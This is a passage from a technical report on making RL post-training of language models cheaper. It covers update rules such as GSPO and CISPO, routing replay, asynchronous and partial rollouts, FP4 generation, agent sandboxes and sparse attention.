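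$$s = (r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T)^{1/T} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log r_t\Big)$$

It then clips $s$ the way GRPO clips each $r_t$. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, and the update includes either the whole answer or none of it.

Suppose an answer has four tokens, with ratios 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. Their product is 1.08, and the fourth root of that is about 1.02. The first token's probability has changed a lot, but the probability of the whole answer has hardly changed. With the limits Qwen chose, 0.8 and 1.27, GRPO would drop the first token if the answer was right and keep the other three.

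GSPO's limits have to be much tighter because averages over long answers stay very close to 1. Qwen used 0.9997 and 1.0004, which would exclude this four-token answer if it was correct. The limits are less severe at more realistic lengths. If all other ratios are exactly 1, a single ratio of 1.5 barely pushes a 1,000-token answer over the upper limit, and a 10,000-token answer would need ten such ratios.

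Zheng and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B with both methods, making four updates per batch. GSPO trained stably. For the same compute and the same number of questions, it scored higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 and on two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the team carefully tuned GRPO's clipping limits. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of the tokens as GRPO and still learned faster, which suggests that much of what GRPO learned from was noise. Zheng and colleagues show GSPO's advantage as curves and give no speed-up factor, so it is hard to convert into GPU-hours.

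GSPO might also save a step. Training software usually runs each answer through the old policy again, because it can't rely on the probabilities from the generation software. Zheng and colleagues expect GSPO to make this extra pass unnecessary, because a ratio averaged over thousands of tokens tolerates small differences in the probabilities better, but they did not measure the saving. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the saving for their own method, which needs no old probabilities. Training time fell by about 18% on average, on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

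GSPO's ratio $s$ isn't a true importance ratio either. The exact correction for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, which is about 55 for a 10,000-token answer whose token ratios have a geometric mean of 1.0004. Taking the root keeps the number small, but the result is no longer the exact correction, so $s$ instead measures how far the policy has moved on that answer. This may be all that training needs. When Zhang, Kim and colleagues removed the ratio's correcting role from GRPO, DAPO and GSPO but kept the clipping, training stayed stable. When they removed the clipping from GRPO, training became unstable.

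### Routing replay

Before GSPO, the Qwen team handled shifting experts with routing replay, which records the experts the old policy used for each token and makes the new policy use the same ones when computing the ratio. Without replay, GRPO did not converge properly on the 30-billion-parameter model, but GSPO did. Zheng, Liu and colleagues counted this as an advantage because replay takes memory and communication and ties the model to old choices of experts.

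*Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on a training system, gives the record's size as one 32-bit integer for each token, layer and selected expert. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that comes to about 1.5 kilobytes per token, or 126 gigabytes for a batch of 8,192 answers of 10,000 tokens. The time replay adds depends on the software. According to *Relax* (2026), replay made each training step 32% longer on the open-source framework veRL but only 1.9% longer on the Relax system, which moves the records in the background.

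Those figures are for a later version, rollout routing replay, from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It replays the experts that the generation software chose, whereas Qwen's original version replays those that the training software chose for the old policy. The later version therefore corrects for rounding differences as well as updates.

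In December 2025, five months after GSPO, the Qwen team partly reversed its view of token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues went back to one ratio per token and gave a mathematical reason why this can work. If each token ratio is $1 + \delta_t$ and every $\delta_t$ is small, then

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

so optimising token by token is nearly the same as optimising the whole answer. The approximation fails when ratios are far from 1. For the four tokens above it gives 1.2, while the true product is 1.08. The aim is then to keep the ratios close to 1, which both clipping and routing replay help to do.

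They used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to test this on a 30-billion-parameter model. With one update per batch, a simple policy gradient corrected for the mismatch between the two programs was the most stable method, and replay did not help. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early if either clipping or replay was missing. The original form of replay worked better at two updates, but only the rollout version kept training stable at four and eight. They did not test clipping by whole answers, so these results don't show that GSPO is worse.

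### CISPO: a capped weight for every token

MiniMax had found a different fault in GRPO. In early experiments for its M1 model, GRPO failed to produce long chains of reasoning. The company traced this to words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The base model gave these words low probabilities, so a single update could push their ratios past the limit. GRPO then left them out of the rest of the 16 updates MiniMax made on each batch. DAPO's higher limit did not help enough.

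*MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduces CISPO, short for Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling. CISPO caps the weight of a token but never drops the token:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t} \text{sg}\big(\min(r_{i,t},\, 1+\varepsilon)\big)\, \hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the total number of tokens in the group of answers, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means that the software treats the capped ratio as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. PPO and GRPO compute the gradient through the ratio itself, so a token whose ratio is capped contributes no gradient, whereas CISPO uses the ratio only to set how strongly each token counts.

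The table shows the weights for the four tokens with ratios 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, before multiplication by the advantage. CISPO's cap is set to 1.27 for this example, the same as GRPO's upper limit.

| Method | Weights if the answer is right | Weights if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.5, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 |
| GSPO | 0 for all four | 1.02 for all four |
| CISPO | 1.27, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.27, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 |

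The drawback of CISPO is that it keeps pushing a token's probability in the same direction with each update on the same batch, even after that probability has moved a long way. *DISPO* (2026), which presents a successor to CISPO, makes this point and adds that CISPO uses the same limits for right and wrong answers.

CISPO's components also predate MiniMax. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) describe CISPO in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* as a simple combination of the ordinary policy gradient with truncated importance sampling, which they credit to a 2008 paper by Ionides.

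MiniMax compared the three methods by training Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's math problems. CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many steps, which MiniMax calls a twofold speed-up. CISPO borrows dynamic sampling and the length penalty from DAPO, so a step should take about as much compute with either method, and GPU-hours should also fall by about half. The evidence is a single test by CISPO's inventors, on one model and one kind of problem.

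### What the MiniMax-M1 run cost

MiniMax trained M1 with CISPO on 512 H800 chips in three weeks and put the rental cost at $534,700, or a little over $2 per GPU-hour. The run took about 258,000 GPU-hours, 1.8 times as many as DeepSeek's two RL runs for R1. M1 has 456 billion parameters, fewer than R1, but it was trained to write answers of up to 80,000 tokens. It scored 86.0% on AIME 2024, against 79.8% for the original R1.

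The figure covers only the RL run. MiniMax had first continued pre-training the base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on worked examples. It is also impossible to say how much of the low cost is due to CISPO, because M1's attention design reduces the compute needed to generate long answers, and MiniMax published no full run of M1 with another update rule.

CISPO alone did not make the run stable. At first the reward did not grow, because the generation and training programs computed different probabilities for the same tokens. MiniMax fixed this by computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision. The optimizer's default settings were also unsuitable for M1's tiny gradients. Some answers repeated endlessly, so the software now stops an answer after 3,000 consecutive tokens that each have a probability above 0.99. When MiniMax raised the length limit from 40,000 towards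 80,000 tokens, the ends of answers became garbled, because wrong answers had grown longer much faster than right ones and their negative updates accumulated at the end. MiniMax's fixes included lowering the cap in CISPO.

### How stability saves compute

The most obvious saving comes from avoiding failed runs. If a run the size of M1's collapsed two thirds of the way through and the developers had to start again, they would lose about $356,000 of chip time. Labs rarely publish their failed runs, so outsiders can't tell how much GSPO or CISPO has saved this way.

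A stable rule also lets developers make several updates from one batch, in one of two ways. The first is to generate a very large batch and split it, using each answer for only one update. Zheng, Lin and colleagues explain that labs do this because extra chips let them generate more answers at once but don't make each answer finish sooner. With enough chips, a lab can generate 8,192 answers in the time that 1,024 would take and make eight updates from them. The compute per update stays about the same (5 to 6 GPU-hours in the Qwen tests), but the run finishes sooner.

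The other way is to train on the same answers repeatedly, which does save compute. If generation takes 80% of the GPU-hours, using every answer twice cuts the GPU-hours per update by 40%, and using it four times cuts them by 60%. But updates from old answers improve the model less, and too many wreck it. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the same answers up to 16 times. GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes and had collapsed by 16 in most set-ups. Replacing clipping with a smooth penalty kept training stable for longer and matched GRPO's accuracy.

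*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives an idea of how much time a method can save by tolerating older answers. Its modified GRPO cut generation time by a factor of 1.87 compared with M2PO, a competing method, with similar accuracy. Total time fell by a factor of only 1.49, consistent with generation taking about 70% of the M2PO run.

### Tests by other groups

Khatri and colleagues, a team led by Meta, ran the largest outside test, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. On a model with 8 billion parameters, GSPO and CISPO both levelled off at a clearly higher success rate than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. If DAPO levels off lower, extra compute won't let it catch up, so a single speedup figure such as "twice as fast" understates the difference on long runs and may overstate it on short ones.

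Results on other tasks vary. On questions about very long documents, *LongR* (2026) reports similar gains from CISPO, GSPO and DAPO, with DAPO the most balanced. In agent tasks with many turns, *ARLArena* (2026) finds that clipping by whole answers, as GSPO does, is a key factor in keeping training stable. In *PR²* (2026), Dong, Chen and colleagues at Rutgers University, AMD and MBZUAI tested GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B. It reached about 31% on AIME 2024, against 28% for routing replay. Their own method, which predicts the experts the model will use after the coming updates and replays those, reached 40%.

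It is still unclear whether CISPO is stable enough. Zheng, Lin and colleagues at Qwen criticise it for never dropping a token, citing a test in which their own method collapsed when they removed clipping. That version still capped the weights at 5, so it was close to CISPO with a loose cap. But Khatri and colleagues trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, with CISPO for 50,000 GPU-hours without a collapse. The Qwen test was harsher in one respect, because it generated answers in low-precision 8-bit arithmetic.

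The choice matters less when developers make only one update per batch. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) shows that a common form of GRPO then has the same gradient as CISPO, even with old answers, because the policy has not yet changed when the software checks the clipping limit.

Qwen has already developed a successor to GSPO, called SAPO. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that GSPO throws away a whole answer when a few tokens push it over the limit. SAPO returns to token ratios but replaces the hard limit with a factor that is 1 when the ratio is 1 and shrinks smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1. The factor shrinks faster in wrong answers, which cause more instability. In Qwen's tests, SAPO reached higher accuracy than GSPO and GRPO before it too showed signs of instability.

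### Who uses these rules

Qwen used GSPO for its Qwen3 models and SAPO for Qwen3-VL, which also handles images. Routing replay is still in use, despite the claim that GSPO made it unnecessary. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) at Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tencent treat it as a normal part of RL for mixture-of-experts models in *Harnessing Routing Foresight for Micro-step-level MoE load balancing in RL Post-training*. They use the recorded routing choices to spread work evenly over the chips, which made training up to 1.45 times as fast on 64 GPUs. But the reference run for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in *Miles v0.1* leaves replay off.

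In the United States, Khatri and colleagues included CISPO and MiniMax's 32-bit last layer in ScaleRL, their recommended recipe. The 32-bit layer alone raised the success rate at which training levelled off from 0.52 to 0.61. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites their results as a reason for using CISPO, and *RLAX* (2025), which describes an RL system for Google's TPU chips, lists CISPO among its update rules. Researchers at Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University (He et al.) use routing replay in their method. These are research papers and shared software, so they don't show which rule any US company used for its commercial models.

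## Partial and asynchronous rollouts: keeping chips busy during answer generation

Better update rules help a model learn more from each batch of answers. Chinese labs have also cut the GPU-hours needed to generate each batch, largely by giving work to chips that would otherwise sit idle. The potential savings are large because generation takes up much of a training step. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which it took about 70%, 85% and more than 90% of a synchronous step. In their own test, it took 49% with the shorter answers typical of a commercial service and 58% with answers that contained long reasoning.

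### Waiting for the longest answer

Suppose eight chips each write one answer at 50 tokens a second. Seven answers have 3,000 tokens each and take one minute, and the eighth has 30,000 tokens and takes ten. A synchronous update has to wait for the eighth answer, so the other seven chips each sit idle for nine minutes. The chips work for 17 of their 80 combined minutes and are idle 79% of the time. With 100 chips and one long answer, the idle share is 89%.

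In practice a chip writes dozens of answers at once, so it rarely stops completely. But if 63 of its 64 answers finish after one minute and the last takes ten, the chip spends nine minutes writing a single answer. It has to read the model's parameters from memory for every new token whether it is writing one answer or 64, so most of its capacity goes to waste.

Adding chips doesn't solve this, according to *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), because spreading the same batch over more chips leaves each with fewer answers to write in parallel, until memory speed becomes the limit and extra chips barely help. The conference presentation of *AReaL* illustrates the waiting with a batch in which most answers take ten minutes and one takes two hours.

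### Partial rollouts

Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025, describes a simple remedy that gives each generation phase a token budget. Answers that finish within the budget go on to scoring and training. The software stores unfinished answers in a buffer, and the updated model continues them in the next phase.

With a budget of 3,000 tokens, the generation phase in the example lasts one minute instead of ten. The long answer takes ten training steps, and the other seven chips start new questions in each step. Moonshot still described its system as synchronous, because generation and updating take turns. Moonshot gave no figure for the speed-up.

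Resuming an answer after a parameter update takes extra computation. The KV cache holds intermediate results from the old parameters, so the software has to rebuild the cache by running the text written so far through the new model. The long answer in the example needs nine such passes, the first over 3,000 tokens, the second over 6,000, and so on up to 27,000. Together they process 135,000 tokens for an answer of 30,000. Re-reading is much faster than writing because it runs in parallel.

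*Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL*, a blog post by tongyx361, compares two ways to avoid it. The software can keep the outdated cache, but then the new model continues from results the old model computed. Or it can let the version that started an answer finish it, but then the whole answer comes from an older version than the one being trained on it.

Partial rollouts also produce answers whose tokens come from several versions of the policy. When the long answer in the example is used for training, its opening is nine updates old. The importance ratio can correct for this if the software records each token's probability when it is generated, because every token then has the right denominator. Fu and colleagues prove that such an answer is equivalent to one generated by a single policy that applies each version at the positions where it was in use. The correction is therefore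 valid, but over nine updates it can still be noisy.

### Asynchronous training and stale data

An asynchronous system generates answers and updates the model at the same time. Researchers at Tsinghua University, the financial technology company Ant Group and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published one such system, AReaL, in May 2025. It uses three quarters of the chips to generate answers continuously and the rest to update the model whenever enough finished answers have arrived. When a new version is ready, the chips generating answers pause, load it, rebuild their caches and resume the answers they were generating.

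The drawback is stale data: the model trains on answers that older versions wrote. AReaL limits how old they can get by refusing to start new answers when

$$\Big\lfloor \frac{N_r - 1}{B} \Big\rfloor > i + \eta$$

where $N_r$ is the number of answers started so far, including the new one, $B$ is the number of answers in a training batch, $i$ is the current version of the policy and $\eta$ is the maximum staleness. With batches of 512 answers and $\eta = 4$, a policy at version 10 can start answers up to number 7,680. The model will train on that answer at version 14, four versions later. Setting $\eta$ to 0 gives ordinary synchronous training.

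PPO's clipping copes badly with old answers. Suppose a token in a right answer had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it, and later updates have raised that to 0.15. Its ratio is already 1.5, above the usual limit of 1.2, so the token contributes nothing to the new update. AReaL therefore uses two reference policies:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}} \min\big(u_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(u_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

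Here $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ is the policy that generated the token and $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the policy just before the current update. The fraction in front corrects for the token having come from an older policy, and the clipping limits only how far the current update can go. In the example, the token gets a fixed weight of 1.5, while $u_t$ starts at 1 and can rise to 1.2. Jacob Hilton, Karl Cobbe and John Schulman proposed this "decoupled" objective in 2022 and tested it on games.

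Fu and colleagues measured how much staleness a model of 1.5 billion parameters tolerates when it learns mathematics:

| Maximum staleness, in updates | Tokens trained on per second | AIME 2024, ordinary PPO | AIME 2024, decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129,000 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 269,000 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 357,000 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 372,000 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 382,000 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
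| No limit | 397,000 | 34.0% | 36.9% |

Most of the speedup comes from the first few updates of staleness. Letting answers be one update old doubles throughput, while removing a four-update limit adds only 11%. Accuracy starts to fall at higher staleness than this, so a moderate limit gives most of the speedup without losing accuracy, provided that the update rule corrects for the answers' age.

The full training runs took place on a cluster of Nvidia H800s. Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with verl, ByteDance's open-source framework, and with a synchronous version of AReaL itself. The table gives training time in hours:

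| Model and task | H800 chips | verl | AReaL, synchronous | AReaL, asynchronous | Speed-up over verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, math | 128 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 2.3× |
| 7 billion, math | 192 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 2.1× |
| 14 billion, code | 256 | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 2.0× |
| 32 billion, code | 384 | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 1.5× |

The headline 2.77× speedup compares the asynchronous system with its own synchronous version on the smallest model. The gain over verl, whose training hours Fu and colleagues estimated from its measured throughput, is smaller. It falls to 1.5× on the largest model, which is still many times smaller than the models frontier labs train. All the systems reached about the same final scores, so the gains are savings in total GPU-hours and not only faster steps.

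That second check is too rare. Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 methods, and only 12 have reported figures for both how much faster the software runs and how much less data the model needs. A system that processes twice as many tokens per second saves nothing if the model learns half as much from each of the staler tokens.

Most of AReaL's gain comes from generating answers and updating the model at the same time. Continuing interrupted answers, as Moonshot does, accounts for only a modest part. When Fu and colleagues turned this feature off, the chips generating answers had to finish their longest ones before loading a new version of the model, and generation slowed by about a tenth on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a seventh on the 7-billion one.

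Zhipu's open-source framework slime, which the company uses to train its GLM models, also supports asynchronous training. Other labs run training and answer generation on the same chips and rely on partial rollouts. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes such a system for a scientific model. After each update, the system moves the training data off the chips, loads the new parameters for generation, and resumes the paused answers with a correction for their age.

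Using separate groups of chips for generation and updates may especially help Chinese labs. The H20 is better suited to generation than to updates, so a lab could generate answers on H20s and update the model on H800s. AReaL's tests used H800s for both.

### Generating answers in four bits

Another way to speed up generation is to store the model in fewer bits, as DeepSeek did for its V4 models, released in April 2026. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 1.6 terabytes, or the memory of 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company stores the expert weights, which make up most of the model, in FP4, a format with four bits per number. If all the parameters used FP4, they would fit on ten chips.

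Four bits allow at most 16 different values. FP4 uses 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, and each group of 32 weights shares a scale factor. With a scale of 1/128, a weight of 0.027 rounds to 3/128, or about 0.023.

FP4 helps because the chip has to read only half as much data from memory for these weights as it would with the eight-bit format FP8. Today's chips have the same peak calculation speed in both formats, but DeepSeek notes that future chips could in theory do the arithmetic a third more efficiently with FP4.

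Rounding the weights only for generation would widen the mismatch between the generation and training programs, which already makes importance ratios noisy. DeepSeek avoids this by training with the rounded weights too:

- The optimizer keeps an exact 32-bit copy of every weight.
- Before each forward pass, the software rounds the expert weights to FP4 and converts the result to FP8. The conversion loses nothing, because FP8 covers a wider range of values. DeepSeek's existing FP8 training software therefore needs no changes.
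- In the backward pass, the software computes the gradient for the rounded weights and applies it to the exact copy, as if the rounding had not happened.

Small updates thus accumulate in the exact copy until a weight rounds to the next FP4 value. In the example, the rounded weight stays at 3/128 until the exact one passes 0.0273, then jumps to 4/128. The model learns to work with rounded weights, and it writes its training answers with the same weights that DeepSeek later uses to serve customers. DeepSeek did not publish how much this speeds up generation as a whole.

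It may be possible to skip the special training. The US startup Applied Compute ran RL on Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a 16-bit trainer and FP4 generation, and the mismatch between the two was about the same as when both used 16 bits. Applied Compute suspects that this is because only 47% of the parameters that K3 activates for each token are in low precision, so the result might not carry over to other models. LMSYS (2026), a research group that grew out of UC Berkeley, trained directly on K3's FP4 weights, updating only a small set of added parameters. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 43.3% to 76.7% in 12 hours.

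### Why interrupted answers must not start again

DeepSeek runs many jobs on one shared cluster, and its scheduler can stop any of them to make room for a more urgent one. Chips also fail, and both kinds of interruption happen often enough in long RL runs that the company built a generation service to tolerate them.

The service appends each new token to a log for that answer. If the scheduler stops the job, the service saves the log and the KV cache and later continues from the same point. If a chip fails and the cache is lost, the service rebuilds the cache by running the logged tokens through the model once. The log is tiny, about 120 kilobytes for a 30,000-token answer at four bytes per token.

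Discarding the unfinished answers and starting again would waste compute and distort training. Suppose half of the model's answers to a question take one minute and half take ten, and interruptions arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average. A one-minute answer finishes 90% of the time and a ten-minute answer 37% of the time. If the service draws a new answer after each interruption, 71% of the finished answers will be short, even though the model generates both kinds equally often. Training on this sample makes the model more likely to give short answers, whether or not they are better.

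DeepSeek mentions that starting again is correct if the software is fully deterministic, because it can then repeat the random choices of the first attempt and get the same answer. But generating every token a second time takes far longer than reading the tokens back from a log.

The log solves a problem that any lab with a shared cluster has. It is most useful to a lab that runs RL on whatever chips its other jobs leave free. That fits a company short of chips, but *DeepSeek-V4* gives only utilisation and hardware failures as reasons for the design.

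### Sandboxes for agents

A model learning to act as an agent also has to wait for its tools. It writes a command, a sandbox (an isolated simulated computer) runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. Thousands of rollouts need thousands of sandboxes, and a paused rollout's sandbox must be in the same state when the rollout resumes.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes DeepSeek's sandbox system, which manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once on a single cluster. The system logs every command and its result. If the scheduler interrupts a training job, the sandboxes stay in place, and the system replays the recorded results instead of running the commands again. This saves time and prevents errors such as adding the same line to a file twice.

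Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and can read a million tokens. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists persistent rollouts and sandboxes among the advances that made RL possible at that length. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer, generation pauses once a set fraction of the rollouts has finished, and the unfinished ones resume in the next step. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes during training and evaluation.

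A sandbox can sit idle for about 98% of its lifetime while the model generates text, so Moonshot's software freezes it during that time. Saving the sandbox's state takes 133 milliseconds and waking it takes 49, and a frozen sandbox uses no processor time or memory. The software can also copy a finished sandbox so that the grading program can't alter the original. Moonshot moved from containers, which share the operating system's core with the host machine, to small virtual machines after agents had crashed the shared core. It released the software as open source under the name AgentENV, which can copy a running sandbox up to 16 times on the same machine, according to Open Source For You. AgentENV builds on Firecracker, a virtual machine program from Amazon.

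Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that agent RL for its larger model, which has 1.02 trillion parameters, cost $2.6 million, about five times what MiniMax spent on M1. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 rollouts totaling 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. Generation accounted for 43.8% of the cost, model updates for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%.

Generation's share is much lower than the 70% to 90% in reasoning runs. One likely reason is that the update has to process the large amount of text an agent reads from its tools, as well as the text the model wrote. Even if generation had used no compute, the run's total would have fallen by a factor of only 1.8, so further work on rollouts can save less compute for agents than for long mathematical reasoning.

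Xiaomi trains asynchronously with partial rollouts. It chose large batches partly because they mean fewer updates, so the software rebuilds the caches of interrupted rollouts less often. Across 25 sources of tasks, the average rollout varied 90-fold in tokens and 66-fold in time, so without a correction quick tasks would be overrepresented. Xiaomi's scheduler keeps the mix constant by giving slow tasks more parallel rollouts. At the start of a run, the first answers to arrive from slow sources are the shorter ones, which is the length bias DeepSeek warned about. Xiaomi reduces this bias by reusing complete groups of rollouts stored earlier.

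Faster sandboxes don't necessarily make training faster. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that ran millions of sandboxes in production, reports that starting them in advance made grading begin sooner but tied up more processors. Paired training runs did not establish a lasting speed-up. Most published sandbox figures, including Moonshot's, are start and resume times, so they are weak evidence of compute saved.

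### US systems and who came first

Asynchronous RL is older than any of these systems. Fu and colleagues trace it to game-playing programs, including DeepMind's IMPALA (2018) and the system OpenAI used to train an AI to play the video game Dota 2 (2019). Both used separate machines for playing and learning and dealt with stale data.

US groups worked on the same idea for language models at the same time as Chinese groups. In March 2025, two months before AReaL, a team that included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*. That spring, DeepCoder, a coding model from a Berkeley project and the company Together AI, overlapped generation and training by one step. Meta described an asynchronous system, LlamaRL, in the same month as AReaL. No law kept these teams from using Nvidia's best chips, but they still had a reason to keep their chips busy, since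 idle chips waste money.

By contrast, the idea of partial rollouts, which continue an unfinished answer after an update, seems to have spread from *Kimi k1.5*, at least among the labs that publish. Fu and colleagues compare their interruptible generation to Moonshot's method, and Xiaomi cites Moonshot as its source.

Software for this kind of training now exists in both countries. Zhang and colleagues find that slime and AReaL, as well as Nvidia's NeMo RL and Berkeley's SkyRL, have tools for speeding up rollouts and controlling differences between policy versions. In November 2025 the San Francisco company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model, and the asynchronous framework used to train it. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues report in *INTELLECT-3* that they started from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

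Chinese developers borrow from the United States too. Xiaomi records which candidate tokens the model could choose from at each position so that the trainer computes the same probabilities as the generator. It credits this method partly to Microsoft's AI team. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a Microsoft framework, reports that slime relies on sandboxes from the US company E2B, while an agent module for ByteDance's verl can use sandboxes from Modal, another US company. Microsoft's framework runs on a lab's own machines because commercial sandboxes can be expensive at the scale of RL.

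## Sparse and linear attention: cheaper long answers

Better scheduling keeps chips busy during generation, but it doesn't reduce the computation each token needs. That computation grows with the length of the text because of attention, the part of a language model that uses information from earlier tokens. Chinese labs have reduced the computation attention needs in two ways. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens, while linear attention condenses them into a fixed-size table. DeepSeek has worked on sparse attention, and Moonshot and MiniMax have tried both.

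### Why attention gets more expensive

In each layer of the model, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, the software multiplies its query by the key of every token so far, which gives each one a relevance score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

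Here $d$ is the length of a key. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This weighting is called softmax, and attention that scores every earlier token is called full attention. Each layer runs many copies of the calculation, called heads, in parallel.

An answer of 3,000 tokens takes about 4.5 million comparisons per head in each layer. An answer of 30,000 tokens, ten times as long, takes a hundred times as many, or 450 million.

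The KV cache, which stores the keys and values, causes a second problem. To write token 30,000, the chip has to read the cache entries of all earlier tokens, which adds to the memory traffic that already limits generation. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao et al., 2025) cites estimates that attention takes 70–80% of the time per token with a 64,000-token context.

Long texts are much more common in RL than in most pre-training. DeepSeek began pre-training V4 on sequences of 4,000 tokens, while reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per answer. Agents also have to keep reading tool results, and Xiaomi's agent rollouts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Yuan and colleagues name RL as one of the stages that need more efficient attention, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) calls ordinary attention a substantial obstacle to effective post-training.

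### DeepSeek's sparse attention

DeepSeek published Native Sparse Attention (NSA) with Peking University and the University of Washington in February 2025. In NSA, each new token looks at three selections of the earlier text:

- Summaries of the whole text, one for every 16 tokens. Each summary covers 32 tokens, so neighbouring summaries overlap.
- The full entries of 16 blocks of 64 tokens each. The software picks most of these blocks by how well their summaries match the query.
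- The last 512 tokens.

With 65,536 tokens of context, the model reads 5,632 entries for each new token: 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones. Full attention reads 11.6 times as many, and Yuan and colleagues expect text generation to speed up by about that factor. This figure is calculated, but they also measured attention on eight Nvidia A100s, where the forward pass ran up to 9 times as fast and the backward pass up to 6 times.

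All three factors apply only to attention. If attention takes 75% of the time per token, making it 11.6 times faster makes text generation 3.2 times faster overall.

To check quality, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with 27 billion parameters, one with NSA and one with full attention. NSA averaged 45.6% on nine general benchmarks, against 44.3% for full attention. It scored slightly lower on two of them, a knowledge test (56.5% against 56.7%) and a programming test (46.6% against 48.2%). It also scored higher on average on long-document tests, but lower on summarising government reports.

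They did not test RL, because they considered it of limited use on models this small. Instead, they fine-tuned both models on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. With answers of up to 16,384 tokens, the NSA model scored 14.6% on AIME 2024 and the full-attention model scored 9.2%. We can't learn much about strong reasoning models from scores this low.

DeepSeek's next design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), differs from NSA in several ways. DSA selects individual tokens, whereas NSA selected blocks because chips read neighbouring data faster. DeepSeek added DSA to a finished model, V3.1-Terminus, although Yuan and colleagues had argued for training with sparse attention from the start. DSA also relies on a separately trained scorer, even though Yuan and colleagues had found that using one to choose blocks made a 3-billion-parameter model learn less well.

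This scorer, the "lightning indexer", rates every earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\, \text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights $w_{t,j}$ set how much each of the indexer's heads contributes to a token's rating. The model then applies ordinary attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest ratings. For a 30,000-token answer, this cuts the comparisons per head from 450 million to about 59 million. For a 2,000-token answer, it saves nothing. The indexer still rates every earlier token, so its computation grows with the square of the length, but it has few heads and uses eight-bit numbers.

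DeepSeek trained DSA in two stages. First it froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. Then it turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it. The conversion therefore requires considerable compute.

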